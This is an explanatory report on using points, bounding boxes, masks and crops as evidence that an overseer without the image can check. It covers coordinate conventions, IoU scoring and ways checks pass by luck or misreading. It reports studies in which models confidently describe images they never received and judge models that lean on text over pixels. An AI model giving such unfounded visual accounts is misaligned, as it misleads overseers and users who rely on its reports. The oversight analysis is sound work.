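# Points, bounding boxes, segmentation masks and crops as checkable evidence for claims about images

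## What does checking a claim about an image involve when you cannot see the image?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can describe a photograph, read a label or count the people in a room. Many such models can also mark the part of the image that an answer rests on, with a point, a bounding box, a segmentation mask or a crop. Robots use these marks to locate what to grasp, and programs that operate a computer use them to locate what to click. The marks can also serve as evidence for the answer. Chris Clark, who leads research on the Molmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, says in Ai2's *Molmo learns to point and act* that a model that points "can show the user exactly where to look". That works for a user who can see the image. An overseer is the person or model that must decide whether to accept a claim about an image.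 The marks are less obviously useful to an overseer who does not have the image, or has far too many images to look at.

An overseer who cannot see the image cannot rely on how convincing an answer sounds, because models can describe visual details, and even answer correctly, without using an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without supplying the images. Across 20 categories of question, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add to a prompt, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and ones the models wrote with an image in view. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions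 from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average without receiving any X-rays.

### Who lacks the image

Some overseers are text-only models. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had two models with access to an image argue before a judge that saw only text. They warn that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description can lead such a judge to a wrong conclusion, and they suggest giving the judge partial visual access or tying the arguments more firmly to the image.

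A judge that cannot see the image can still be accurate if it has a reference containing the information it needs. *VisionThink* (2025) used a text-only model to compare answers with reference answers, and a user study of 1,000 cases found no misjudgments. In *EviSafe* (2026), a test of how models handle risky scenes, a GPT-5.4 judge with a reference but no images agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of the models' main safety decisions. The overseer considered here has no such reference.

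Other overseers are people, and they may see only fragments of the image. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes a 2018 experiment in which debaters revealed information to a limited judge who had to classify an image. Blind and low-vision people face the problem every day because they cannot compare a description with the picture. According to *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), they often turn to sighted people when the stakes are high. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) adds that heatmaps, which color the parts of an image that influenced a model, make checking harder still because the explanation is itself a picture, and the same must be true of a red rectangle drawn on a photograph.

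Some reviewers can open any image but cannot open them all. Computer-use agents, which operate software through its screen, leave a long trail of screenshots. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that a failure may show in just one of them, deep in the run. *AgentHorizon* (2026) notes that experienced reviewers can settle such cases one by one, but that this is expensive. In an example from *VeriCUA* (2026), an agent on a phone had to choose a park and gave a plausible final answer. A map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park, but two of three automated judges accepted the wrong answer. To be useful to a reviewer in this position, a mark has to identify the screenshot as well as the place in it.

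### Four ways to mark a place

An invented photograph of a kitchen, 1,000 pixels wide and 800 high, helps to show how the formats differ. A red mug stands on the counter. Its bounding box runs from (400, 300) to (500, 420), with each pair giving the distance in pixels across and then down from the top left corner of the image. A second mug stands half behind a kettle. There is also a thin cable, some spilled milk and a bunch of grapes. A model claims that there is a red mug on the counter.

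A point is one pair of coordinates, here perhaps (450, 360), that the model places on the thing it claims is in the image. *PointArena* (2025), a benchmark for pointing, defines it as (x, y), where x runs from 0 to W − 1 and y from 0 to H − 1 for an image W pixels wide and H pixels high. *PointRL* (2026) notes that the same pair can serve as a click, a target for a robot's hand or a prompt for a segmentation model.

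A bounding box is an upright rectangle around the object a claim describes, given by four numbers, such as (400, 300, 500, 420) in pixels for a red mug. Many models instead give normalized coordinates, which are fractions of the image's width and height, often scaled to run from 0 to 1000. In an image 1000 pixels wide and 800 high, the mug's box then becomes (400, 375, 500, 525). A checker who reads those numbers as pixels will look at a patch that starts 75 pixels too low and may well report that the mug is missing.

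A mask is a yes-or-no label for every pixel. Formally, it is an array M of zeros and ones with H rows and W columns. The mask for the kitchen image has 800,000 labels, with a one at each pixel the model predicts is part of the mug.

A crop is a rectangular piece of the image, supplied as pixels. A crop cut exactly to the mug's box is 100 by 120 pixels.

Points, boxes and masks contain no pixels, unlike crops. A text-only judge who receives the box (400, 300, 500, 420) learns where the model places a mug, but not whether a mug is there. The judge can check whether the coordinates fall inside the image, whether a claim of two mugs comes with two boxes, and whether a mug "left of the kettle" has a smaller horizontal coordinate than the kettle. But these checks only test whether the model's output is consistent, and a model that invented the whole scene could pass them all. Coordinates commit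 the model to a specific location, but they are not evidence that the claim is true until something with access to the image inspects that location.

A crop contains pixels from the image but not what surrounds them. It can show that a mug is red but not that it is the leftmost mug in the kitchen. Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* when they cropped the crowded scenes in their benchmark, MIMO-Bench. Their descriptions often identify an object by its neighbor, so a description is useless if the crop leaves the neighbor out. They discarded cases where no crop could include both the object and its neighbor. In all, they discarded about 7% of the cases, some because nobody could confirm that the things mentioned were in view.

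### Fetching, recognizing, deciding

Whatever the format of the evidence, a person or program checking the claim must fetch the region from the actual image, recognize what is in it, and decide whether that supports the claim.

Fetching the pixels requires access to the image but no judgment. Given the image file and the four numbers of a box, a few lines of code return the same pixels every time. A mask works much the same way, but a point has no extent, so the tool also needs a rule for how much of the surrounding area to cut out. A text-only judge cannot fetch pixels itself, but it can call a tool that does. The overseer needs to control that tool, because if the model under scrutiny cuts its own crop, the overseer has to trust that the pixels come from this photograph and are unaltered.

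Recognizing what a region shows requires a person, an object detector or a second vision-language model. This step is where a mostly automatic check is most likely to go wrong. *MJ1* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, both since superseded, reached only 70% to 76% accuracy as judges on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a test of judging outputs that involve images. Naming what is in a small patch should be easier, so these figures don't carry over directly. A more troubling weakness is that judge models rely on the text. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures this with an "image reliance score", the judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. On one benchmark, according to *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026), supplying the image raised judges' accuracy by less than 5%, and judges tend to favor the more informative of two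 answers even when the image contradicts it. A checker given the claim "there is a red mug here" before it sees the region may simply agree. Asking what the region shows before presenting the claim looks like a simple precaution.

An overseer can judge a claim about an image without seeing the image if they get the recognizer's finding in words. For example, a text-only judge can compare "a red ceramic mug, empty" with the claim that the red mug is full. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) describes a system that sorts claims into those the image supports, those it contradicts and those it leaves undecided. The system draws a box for each supported or contradicted claim. If the claim is contradicted, the box marks what the image shows instead, so a claim that the mug is blue would get a box around the red mug. An undecided claim gets no box, because no region of the image settles it.

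*Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) automates the whole sequence for video. Software extracts the objects and relations from a sentence of a model's reasoning, finds the matching frames, runs an object detector and other recognizers on them, and labels the sentence supported, unsupported or unverifiable. In a validation study with two annotators and 120 reasoning steps, human and automatic labels agreed 86% of the time. The labels indicate whether a sentence is consistent with the visible evidence, not whether it is true. That limit is appropriate, because a region can show spilled milk without showing who spilled it.

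### A right region and a true claim

The region a model marks may not contain the object it is meant to show, and the model's claim about that object may be false. Either error can occur without the other. For example, a box might fit a red mug perfectly while the accompanying claim that the mug is chipped is false. Or the claim that the kitchen contains a red mug might be true, but the box is around the kettle.

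Mundra and colleagues measured how often models get only one of the two right, the answer or the location. Their scenes are deliberately hard, with an average of 47.7 other objects of the same kind as the target, and the questions concern attributes such as color or pattern. They asked six open models, all with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to answer a question and locate the object it was about, either by picking one of four marked boxes or by writing coordinates. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B as percentages of cases. "Wrong object" includes answers with no usable location.

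| How the model located the object | Right object, right answer | Right object, wrong answer | Wrong object, right answer | Wrong object, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked one of four marked boxes | 32.6 | 35.8 | 12.9 | 18.7 |
| Wrote coordinates | 14.5 | 9.9 | 33.3 | 42.2 |

When this model picked the right box, its answer was wrong slightly more often than right. When it wrote coordinates, more than two thirds of its correct answers came with a bad location or none. Across the six models, answers were correct 34.8% to 53.3% of the time when the model picked the right box, 1.7 to 17.1 points better than when it picked a wrong one. These are small models tested on unusually crowded scenes. Stronger models should do better, but wrong locations and wrong answers will probably still occur independently.

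The tests in *MagiC* (2025) also found models that got the relevant detail right but attributed it to an unrelated box. *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to come with less accurate boxes, so a box's accuracy is some evidence of whether the answer is correct, but it doesn't settle the question. An overseer who learns that a box is wrong should therefore discard that evidence and ask again, because the claim may still be true. It also helps to record separately whether the claim is correct and whether the box supports it. One checking prompt in *From Illusion to Intention* (2025) covers both whether the answer is correct and whether the box contains all the evidence needed, but it requires a single 1 if both hold and a 0 otherwise. That may be enough for filtering training data, but an overseer who receives a 0 can't tell whether the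 answer, the box or both were at fault.

### Scoring a region

Researchers who know the true region can score a model's marks against it. The overseer of a single claim has no true region to compare with, so they can use these scores to judge how far to trust the model's marks in general, but not to determine whether a particular box is right.

For boxes and masks the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area that they cover together:

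$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

A perfect match has an IoU of 1, and no overlap gives 0. Suppose a model draws the red mug's box at the correct size but 20 pixels too far right. The true box and the drawn one each cover 12,000 pixels and share 9,600, so the IoU is 9,600 / 14,400, or about 0.67. A box with the correct left edge and height but twice the width scores 0.5, although it contains the whole mug.

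A common rule accepts a box at an IoU of 0.5 or more. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes...*, use that rule and treat a box with an IoU below 0.1 as lying on another object. The distinction matters because a checker can still see the red mug in a loose box around it, but not in a box on another object. Across six models, wrong-object boxes made up 27.8% to 48.3% of all errors, and 72.6% of them covered another object that annotators had marked. In those cases the checker would find a real object, such as the second mug.

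Point accuracy is simpler:

$$\text{point accuracy}=\frac{\text{predicted points inside the true region}}{\text{all predicted points}}$$

By this measure, a point on the mug's rim scores the same as one at its center. *PointArena* uses a stricter rule, under which an answer succeeds only if the number of points equals the number of targets and every target contains at least one point. If someone asks for both mugs and the model puts two points on the red one, its point accuracy is 1, but it fails the task.

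Scores for points and boxes are on different scales. In Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *BEAR*, a benchmark of skills that robots need, human volunteers pointed correctly at ordinary objects 95.5% of the time and drew boxes with an average IoU of 0.83. A point is scored as correct or incorrect, but a box loses IoU when an edge is even slightly off, so these scores don't show that people are worse at drawing boxes.

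When a claim concerns several things at once, what counts is both how many of the reported items are right (precision) and how many of the true items the model reported (recall). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

TP counts the correct reports, FP the false ones and FN the items that the model missed. A model that should mark both mugs but marks only the red one has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.67. If it also draws a box around the kettle, its F1 falls to 0.5. Scoring boxes also requires a rule for what counts as correct. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) describes a test that requires at least 50% overlap.

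Published IoU averages can exclude unreadable answers. *SciEGQA* (2025), a dataset of questions about scientific documents, leaves answers that software can't parse out of its mean IoU, but counts them as zero when computing the share of answers above a given IoU. A model that often writes garbled coordinates can therefore score well on the first measure and poorly on the second. The reference region is also a matter of judgment. When people marked the evidence for answers on document pages for *ViDoRe V3* (2026), their boxes agreed with one another at an average IoU of only 0.497, slightly below the 0.5 usually required to count a box as correct.

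## How do models point, and what does a point commit them to?

A model can point by writing coordinates as text or by selecting a piece of the image directly. Ai2's Molmo models began with the first method and later moved to the second.

### Coordinates as text

Ai2 released the first Molmo models in September 2024, along with PixMo-Points, the dataset used to train them to point. Human annotators picked something in an image, described it, and then clicked on every instance. Ai2 also collected requests for things that were not in the image, so that the models would learn not to point at something else. The set has 2.3 million pairs of a question and its points, from 428,000 images. A smaller companion set contains answers that include points as supporting evidence, which is closer to the use considered here. Ai2 labels that set experimental because models sometimes hallucinated more when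 they answered in this style.

The first Molmo wrote each coordinate as a percentage of the image's width or height, to one decimal place. For a point at (450, 360) on the red mug in the kitchen photograph, it would write 45.0 and 45.0. It numbered multiple points from top to bottom and left to right.

Molmo 2, released in December 2025, extended pointing to video and to sets of images. It still wrote points as text, but used three digits for each coordinate, so the same point became 450 450. It also numbered each object and put the image number or video frame time before the points, so a reviewer with a long series of screenshots can tell which one each point refers to.

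A model that points by writing coordinates has to learn how digits correspond to places in an image, and this learned correspondence can break. In *MolmoPoint: Better Pointing for VLMs with Grounding Tokens*, Clark, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve performance on screenshots by cutting each one into as many as 64 pieces, which gives a model more detail. Models that wrote coordinates fell below 10% accuracy, presumably because they could not relate the larger number of pieces to the coordinates they had learned. A model that has pointed accurately may therefore stop doing so if someone changes how the software prepares its images.

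### Selecting a patch

MolmoPoint, which Ai2 released in March 2026, points by selecting part of the image instead of writing coordinates. Like most vision-language models, it first cuts an image into small squares, in this case 14 by 14 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers representing its contents. The language model receives these in groups of four, as image tokens that each cover a patch of 28 by 28 pixels.

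To point, the model produces a special token that stands for "the thing I am pointing at". It converts that token's internal representation, h, into a query, and the representations of all the image tokens, H, into keys. It then scores every patch by how well its key matches the query:

$$q=W_q\,\text{Norm}(h),\qquad K=W_k\,\text{Norm}(H),\qquad s=\frac{K^{\top}q}{\sqrt{M}}$$

The matrices W are learned, Norm rescales the numbers, and M is the length of the query and of each key, which is 512. The model selects the patch with the highest score. It then uses a second special token to choose one of the four squares in that patch by the same kind of matching, using the more detailed features of the individual squares. With a third token, it chooses one of nine positions in a three-by-three grid within the square. Each position is 14/3 (about 4.7) pixels wide.

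Suppose the software cuts the full-size kitchen photograph into about 1,000 patches, starting from the top left corner. The model picks the patch that runs from 448 to 476 pixels across and 336 to 364 down, then the lower left square in that patch, then the lower left position in that square. The center of that position is at about (450, 362), well inside the mug.

The 4.7 pixels refer to the image as the model receives it, so if software shrinks a large photograph first, each position covers more of the original. Written coordinates are nominally finer. Three digits divide a 1,000-pixel width into one-pixel steps, which don't reach 4.7 pixels until the image is about 4,700 pixels wide. But a model that can write precise numbers may still write the wrong ones. Clark and colleagues trained two models on the same screenshots, one that wrote coordinates and one that selected patches. On a test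 with high-resolution screens, the model that selected patches was more accurate by 8 percentage points, and by 9 when it received the extra pieces that had confused the others. Selecting patches is also easier to learn. With only 8,192 training examples, it led by about 20 points of F1.

A model that writes coordinates can produce them without an image, just as the models in the *Mirage* experiments described pictures they had never received. MolmoPoint has to select patches from an image, so an overseer can rule out points invented without one, but the model can still select the wrong patch in a real photograph.

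A text-only judge cannot interpret the special tokens on their own. Clark and colleagues explain that software must keep a map from patches to coordinates when it prepares the image, then use that map to convert the model's choices into a point. A mistake in the map would shift every point, even if the model chose correctly.

### Knowing when to stop

When asked to point at all the mugs, a model has to produce a list of points and determine when the list is complete. In the basic version of the method, once the model began another point, it had to select a patch, even if no patch matched well. It sometimes produced far too many points.

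Clark and colleagues fixed this by adding a "no more points" option, an extra learned key that is scored alongside the keys of the patches. If it scores highest, the model stops pointing. In a smaller training run, the model gave both more than ten points and at least twice the true number 3.6% of the time on a video counting test with the option, and 10.3% without it. On still images the option made much less difference, raising F1 on PixMo-Points from 84.7 to 85.2.

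MolmoPoint must also select image tokens in order, so it cannot go back to a patch that comes before the last one it selected. It also cannot select the same 14-pixel square twice, because such repeats were almost always two points on the same object. These rules reduce double counting, but they can also cause omissions. If the model skips the mug behind the kettle and then selects a later patch, it can't return to add the mug. If the visible parts of two small grapes fall in the same square, only one of them can get a point.

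When MolmoPoint stops pointing, an overseer learns only that no remaining patch scored higher than the option to stop. Clark and colleagues saw the finished model miscount by one when an object appeared many times, and in one of their examples it left out a plate.

### Molmo 3

Ai2 released Molmo 3 on December 3, 2026. Wiggers (2026), in *Molmo 3*, describes it as a family of models that adds an understanding of three-dimensional scenes to Molmo 2's general image and video abilities. According to Local Model Watch's *Ai2、3D理解・グラウンディング特化のオープンVLM「Molmo 3」を公開* (2026), it has separate output modules for pointing and segmentation, and gives positions with special tokens rather than returning to written coordinates. It also accepts points as input, so a user can mark a spot and ask how far it is from the camera.

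The larger change in what a point can express comes from matching it across several views of one scene. Faisal (2026), in *Ai2 Releases Molmo 3, an Open AI Model That Sees in 3D*, reports that the model can do this even when something partly hides the point. In an Ai2 demonstration described in 智东西's *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026), the model searched three views of a room for a gray cat. It marked the cat in two and returned "not visible" for the third, where something blocked the view. On Ai2's test of this skill, which covers both where a point is and whether it is visible, the 8-billion-parameter Molmo 3 scored 83.0, against 68.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 63.7 for Gemini 4 Argon.

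A model can work out where a hidden object must be and point there, but the pixel at that position belongs to whatever is in front of the object. If a model points to the back of the second mug, which is hidden by the kettle, a checker who expects a mug would find the kettle and record an error, unless the point came with a label saying that its target is hidden.

Training a model to match points across views requires labels that are right in every view. 智东西 describes how Ai2 checked each candidate label by comparing depth around the point, other views of the scene and the results of different estimators, then kept the labels that proved reliable. Similarly, if a model's points in two photographs of a kitchen are meant to show the same mug, an overseer could look at both photographs to check that they do.

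### What a point asserts

The meaning of a point depends on the words that come with it. If a model outputs "a red mug" with the point (450, 360), the claim is that this pixel, or one within a few pixels of it, belongs to a red mug. This claim is useful because it is narrow and can turn out to be false. A checker can test it by looking at one spot instead of searching the whole photograph, as they would for "There is a red mug somewhere in the kitchen."

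The point (450, 360) doesn't indicate whether the mug is 20 pixels wide or 200, so it can't support a claim that the mug is large or touches the kettle. It also doesn't distinguish a part from the whole. The same pixel might belong to the mug, to a painted flower on its side and to the group of things on the counter. If the claim is that the flower is red, a point on the mug's plain glaze is wrong, even though it would be right for the mug.

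A point on one mug also doesn't show whether there are other mugs. PixMo-Points annotators marked every instance of what they had described, so Molmo was trained to answer a request for "the mugs" with a full list of points. But a checker can confirm only the points on that list. Two correct points on different mugs establish that there are at least two mugs, not that there are exactly two.

The same coordinates can also be an instruction. Some of Molmo 3's training data pairs the steps of a task with places and directions of movement, such as where to hold a toilet brush and which way to scrub. Ai2 had a model write the steps, and 552 people added about 141,000 points. Here, a point on the handle means that the handle is a good place to grip, which is harder to check than whether the point is on the handle.

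A point may not be a claim that its target exists. In tests on screenshots, Clark and colleagues found that some of their models did not always point when given an instruction, so they forced those models to produce exactly one point. That is reasonable when every test image contains the target. But if an overseer's software did the same, a model asked to point to a blue mug would have to point somewhere even in a kitchen without one. An overseer who wants a point to count as a claim that the target exists has to let the model decline to point.

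### How often would a guess hit?

A model that ignored the photograph could still land on the mug by luck. If the mug fills 80% of its 100 by 120 pixel box, it covers 9,600 pixels. A point placed at random in the photograph hits it with a probability of

$$p=\frac{\text{pixels in the true region}}{\text{pixels in the image}}=\frac{9{,}600}{800{,}000}=0.012$$

or 1.2%. Suppose the counter, by contrast, covers 320,000 pixels. A random point hits it 40% of the time.

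A hit on a small object is much stronger evidence that a model can locate things than a hit on a large one. Suppose that a model that can locate things hits its target 90% of the time, whatever the target's size. A model that guesses would hit the mug 1.2% of the time, so a hit on the mug is 0.9 / 0.012 = 75 times as likely from the first model. An overseer who started out thinking the two models equally likely should now be almost 99% confident that the model located the mug. A guess would hit the counter 40% of the time, so a hit there is only 2.25 times as likely from the first model and should leave the same overseer about 69% confident.

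Extra points invalidate the calculation, because a model that scatters 50 random points over the kitchen has a 45% chance of putting at least one on the mug. The overseer therefore has to see every point the model gave, including the misses. A strict count of points, as in *PointArena*, protects against such lucky hits.

Real guesses are also better than random ones, because photographers tend to put their subject near the middle. The red mug is close to the center of this photograph. A model that always pointed somewhere in a central area 200 pixels wide and 160 high would hit it about a quarter of the time, and a model that had located the mug would be only 3.6 times as likely to hit it. The overseer doesn't know the model's guessing habits, and so doesn't know the true chance of a lucky hit. One easy test is to mirror the photograph and ask again. A model that has located the mug should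 move its point from about 450 pixels across to about 550, while a model that guesses near the middle wouldn't tend to.

All this concerns how far to trust the model, which matters most when an overseer checks a few points and accepts the rest unchecked. It matters less for the claim about the mug, because if a reliable checker finds a red mug at (450, 360), there is a red mug in the kitchen even if the model picked that point by luck.

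### What lies under the point

So far the calculation has assumed that someone knows which pixels belong to the mug. The overseer doesn't, and the image file doesn't record it. A simple program can report that the pixel at (450, 360) is red, which would count against a claim that the mug is blue. But a tomato or a dish towel could be the same red, and telling them apart from the mug still takes a recognizer.

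The recognizer's mistakes limit how much a hit can show. Suppose it reports a mug for 95% of points that lie on one, but also for 5% of points that don't. A model that guesses at random will pass the check about 6% of the time, mostly because of these false alarms. A model that hits the mug 90% of the time will pass 86% of the time. A pass is therefore only about 14 times as likely from the second model as from the first, down from 75 times without the recognizer's errors. For the counter, the ratio falls only from 2.25 to 2.1. With small objects, then, most of the risk of accepting a bad point comes from the recognizer, and a more accurate recognizer would help more than a more precise point.

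A tool that checks a point by cropping the image around it should mark the exact position in the crop and ask what is there. Suppose it only asks whether a square of 200 by 200 pixels around the point contains a mug. A square centered at random overlaps the red mug's box 12% of the time, so this check is ten times easier to pass by luck than one that requires the point itself to be on the mug. It would also accept a point on the kettle next to the mug.

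## How do models write bounding boxes, and what does a box commit them to?

Models write a bounding box as four numbers, but the region those numbers describe depends on the model's format. For the red mug in the kitchen photograph, a Gemini model would write 375, 400, 525, 500, while Qwen3-VL would write 400, 375, 500, 525. Both boxes are correct because the models list the coordinates in different orders. A checker who confuses the two formats will inspect the wrong patch, so an overseer has to know which format a model uses before using its boxes as evidence.

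### Cells, pixels and fractions

*Kosmos-2* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method that uses a coarse grid. The Microsoft model divides every image into 32 columns and 32 rows and has a separate token for each of the 1,024 cells. It writes a box as two tokens, for the cells that contain the box's top left and bottom right corners. The tokens follow the words they belong to, so in a sentence about a mug and a kettle, each phrase can have its own box.

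Alibaba's Qwen models write boxes as ordinary text, and their coordinate scale has changed twice. *Qwen-VL* (2023) and *Qwen2-VL* (2024) normalize coordinates to run from 0 to just under 1000 and put x (horizontal) before y (vertical). Qwen2.5-VL switched to pixels. *PATIMT-Bench* (2025), a test of translating the text in images, lists that model's boxes as absolute positions. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a return to normalized coordinates, now from 0 to 1000, because they work better with images of different sizes and shapes. Software written for one version may therefore misplace boxes from the next.

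Google's Gemini models also use a scale of 0 to 1000, but with y first. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Bounding box detection* multiplies the first number by the image's height and the second by its width, so the four numbers give the box's top, left, bottom and right edges, in that order. Older sample code from Google Cloud (2024) uses the same order.

Two models from 2026 again use dedicated tokens, but with one for each coordinate value instead of one for each cell. *LocateAnything* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses tokens for 0 to 1000 and is trained to produce all four coordinates of a box in a single step. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses tokens for 0 to 999. Both models put x first. The software that turns a model's output into text often strips special tokens, and if it strips these, the box disappears.

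The table shows how each model would write the red mug's box if it received the photograph at full size and located the mug perfectly.

| Model | Order | Scale | The red mug's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | top left cell, then bottom right cell | 32 by 32 grid | column 13, row 13; column 16, row 17 |
| Qwen-VL and Qwen2-VL | x first | 0 to just under 1000 | (400, 375), (500, 525) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | x first | pixels | 400, 300, 500, 420 |
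| Qwen3-VL | x first | 0 to 1000 | 400, 375, 500, 525 |
| Gemini | y first | 0 to 1000 | 375, 400, 525, 500 |
| LocateAnything | x first | 0 to 1000 | 400, 375, 500, 525 |
| GroundAnything | x first | 0 to 999 | 400, 375, 500, 524 |

One model can even use two scales. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, trained a model to write coordinates from 0 to 1000 in one format and from 0 to 100, with one decimal place, in another. The mug's left edge is 400 in the first format and 40.0 in the second. A program that read the second format as the first could place the edge 360 pixels too far to the left.

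### Rounding, and why size matters

All these scales round positions, and Kosmos-2's grid is especially coarse. Each cell covers about 31 by 25 pixels of the kitchen photograph. Software converts a token back into a position by taking the center of its cell, so each edge of a box can be off by up to half a cell, which is about 16 pixels horizontally and 12.5 vertically. The mug's decoded box runs from roughly (391, 313) to (484, 413), and its IoU with the true box is only 0.65, even though the model picked the right cells. If a grape is smaller than a cell, both corners of its box can fall in the same cell, which leaves the decoded box with no width or height.

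On a scale of 0 to 1000, one step in this photograph is 1 pixel across and 0.8 pixels down, so rounding moves an edge by half a pixel at most. In a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, it can move an edge sideways by 2 pixels. GroundAnything's slightly shorter scale adds very little error. Yu and colleagues convert a value v on the scale of 0 to 1000 with

$$q(v)=\left\lfloor\frac{999v+500}{1000}\right\rfloor$$

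where the brackets mean rounding down, and adding 500 makes the result the nearest whole number. The mug's bottom edge, 525, becomes 524. A checker who took that number to be out of 1000 instead of 999 would place the edge 0.8 pixels too high.

How much an error of a few pixels matters depends on the size of the object. If a model draws a box at the correct size but shifts it sideways by d pixels, and the box is w pixels wide, then

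$$\text{IoU}=\frac{w-d}{w+d}$$

as long as d is no larger than w. The mug's box, which is 100 pixels wide, kept an IoU of 0.67 after a shift of 20 pixels, but a shift of only 10 pixels leaves a 20-pixel square at 0.33. To keep an IoU of at least 0.5, the shift can be no more than a third of the width, which allows 33 pixels for the mug but less than 7 for the square. Rounding on Kosmos-2's grid could exceed that by itself.

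A low IoU on a small object can therefore mean that the model's box was only a few pixels off. Half the small square is still inside the shifted box, and a checker who adds a 10-pixel margin on every side will see all of it.

### Reading a box the wrong way

Misreading a convention can cause a much larger error than rounding, and the error is easy to miss. Someone who reads the Gemini box for the red mug, 375, 400, 525, 500, with x first gets a box from (375, 320) to (525, 400) in pixels, which is wider and flatter than the mug. It shares 8,000 pixels with the true box, and together the two cover 16,000, so the IoU is 0.5 and the usual rule would accept it. A person looking at the patch would see most of a red mug, with 20 pixels missing at the top and 20 at the bottom, and would probably accept it too.

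The misread box overlaps the true one because the mug's center, at (450, 450), lies on the diagonal from the top left corner of the photograph to the bottom right. When both axes run from 0 to 1000, swapping x and y reflects a box across that diagonal. A Gemini model would give the box for a clock near the top right corner as 50, 850, 150, 950. Read with x first, those numbers give a box near the bottom left corner that doesn't overlap the true one. There is no overlap when an object's horizontal and vertical ranges have no numbers in common. Someone who tests their software on only a few objects near the middle of a photograph could therefore miss that it has the axes swapped.

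Simple validity checks don't catch swapped axes. Yu and colleagues reject boxes that extend beyond the scale, and boxes whose right edge is left of the left edge or whose bottom is above the top. A box with swapped axes always passes, because every number stays on the scale and each smaller number still comes before its larger partner. The checks do catch some other mistakes. Some datasets write a box as its top left corner followed by its width and height, which for the mug is 400, 300, 100, 120. A program that read the last two numbers as the bottom right corner would put the right edge 300 pixels to the left of the left edge.

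Confusing the scales causes similar trouble. If a checker reads the normalized box 400, 375, 500, 525 as pixels, its IoU with the mug's true box is 0.2. The horizontal coordinates still match, because the photograph is 1,000 pixels wide. In a copy four times as wide and high, the mug would start 1,600 pixels from the left, and the misread box would miss it completely. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 models scored near zero on a medical-image benchmark whose 9,630 questions never specified a coordinate system. The low scores might have come partly from mismatched coordinates rather than failure to find the target, so the researchers scored the same answers both as pixels and as normalized coordinates.

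With pixel coordinates, the checker also needs to know which version of the image the coordinates refer to, because software often shrinks a large image before a model receives it. According to *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives positions in the shrunken image. If software halved the width and height of the kitchen photograph, the mug's box would become 200, 150, 250, 210, which would miss the mug entirely if drawn on the original. Normalized coordinates stay the same when the whole image is shrunk, but padding can change them. If software added 200 blank rows at the bottom to make the photograph square, the mug's vertical range would change from 375–525 to 300–420.

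### Making the convention part of the evidence

A model may not use the coordinate convention it is asked for. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* reports that Gemini 4, when asked to give points in pixels, mixed pixels with normalized coordinates. Of its 94 answers about whole images, 14 contained values above 1000, which could only be pixels, and most of the others were normalized. Gemini 3.8 switched between the two conventions from image to image when its thinking mode was on. When an image was too large for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and was shrunk, the model sometimes gave coordinates for the original image and sometimes for the shrunken one.

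The prompt can also be unclear about the coordinate format. One prompt in *Point-It-Out* (2025) explains to GPT models that x is the column and y is the row, but then asks for "normalized integers" between 0 and 1, when the only integers in that range are 0 and 1.

A checker can infer an uncertain convention from the image. For large images, the researchers who tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 assumed the coordinates referred to the original image if any point lay outside the shrunken one. Otherwise, they chose whichever reading put more points on dark pixels, since the targets were drawn in ink. That is reasonable when measuring how well a model can locate things, but risky for an overseer, because trying several readings gives a false claim several chances to pass. Suppose a recognizer wrongly reports a mug in 5% of patches that don't contain one, and a checker tries both scales and both axis orders,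 accepting the claim when any of the four patches seems to show a mug. If the recognizer's errors are independent, a false claim will pass up to 18.5% of the time.

A box offered as evidence should therefore come with the order of its numbers, their scale, whether they are two corners or a corner and a size, and the dimensions of the image they refer to. The simplest approach is to convert every box to one format as soon as the model produces it. *LookAnything* (2026), which compares many models at following a person's gaze, does this before scoring. Its software divides pixel coordinates by the image's width and height, rescales values that run from 0 to 999, and swaps the axes for Gemini. For an overseer who can't see the photograph, the clearest record may be one that names each edge, such as "left 400, top 300, right 500, bottom 420, in pixels of the original image, 1,000 by 800".

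A conversion only works if the model used the convention the software expects. To check this, the overseer's tool could draw a small colored marker near the top right corner of the image and ask the model to box both the marker and the mug in the same answer. If the marker's box lands on the marker, the mug's box probably uses the expected convention too. The marker's x and y coordinates have to be very different, or the test won't reveal swapped axes.

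### From a spot to an outline

A tight box around the red mug commits the model to where the visible part of the mug ends on all four sides, whereas a point commits it to only one spot. The mug must fit inside the box and touch every edge. A checker who knows where the box is can test this by looking inside it and at a narrow strip around it. If the handle continues into the strip, the box is too small.

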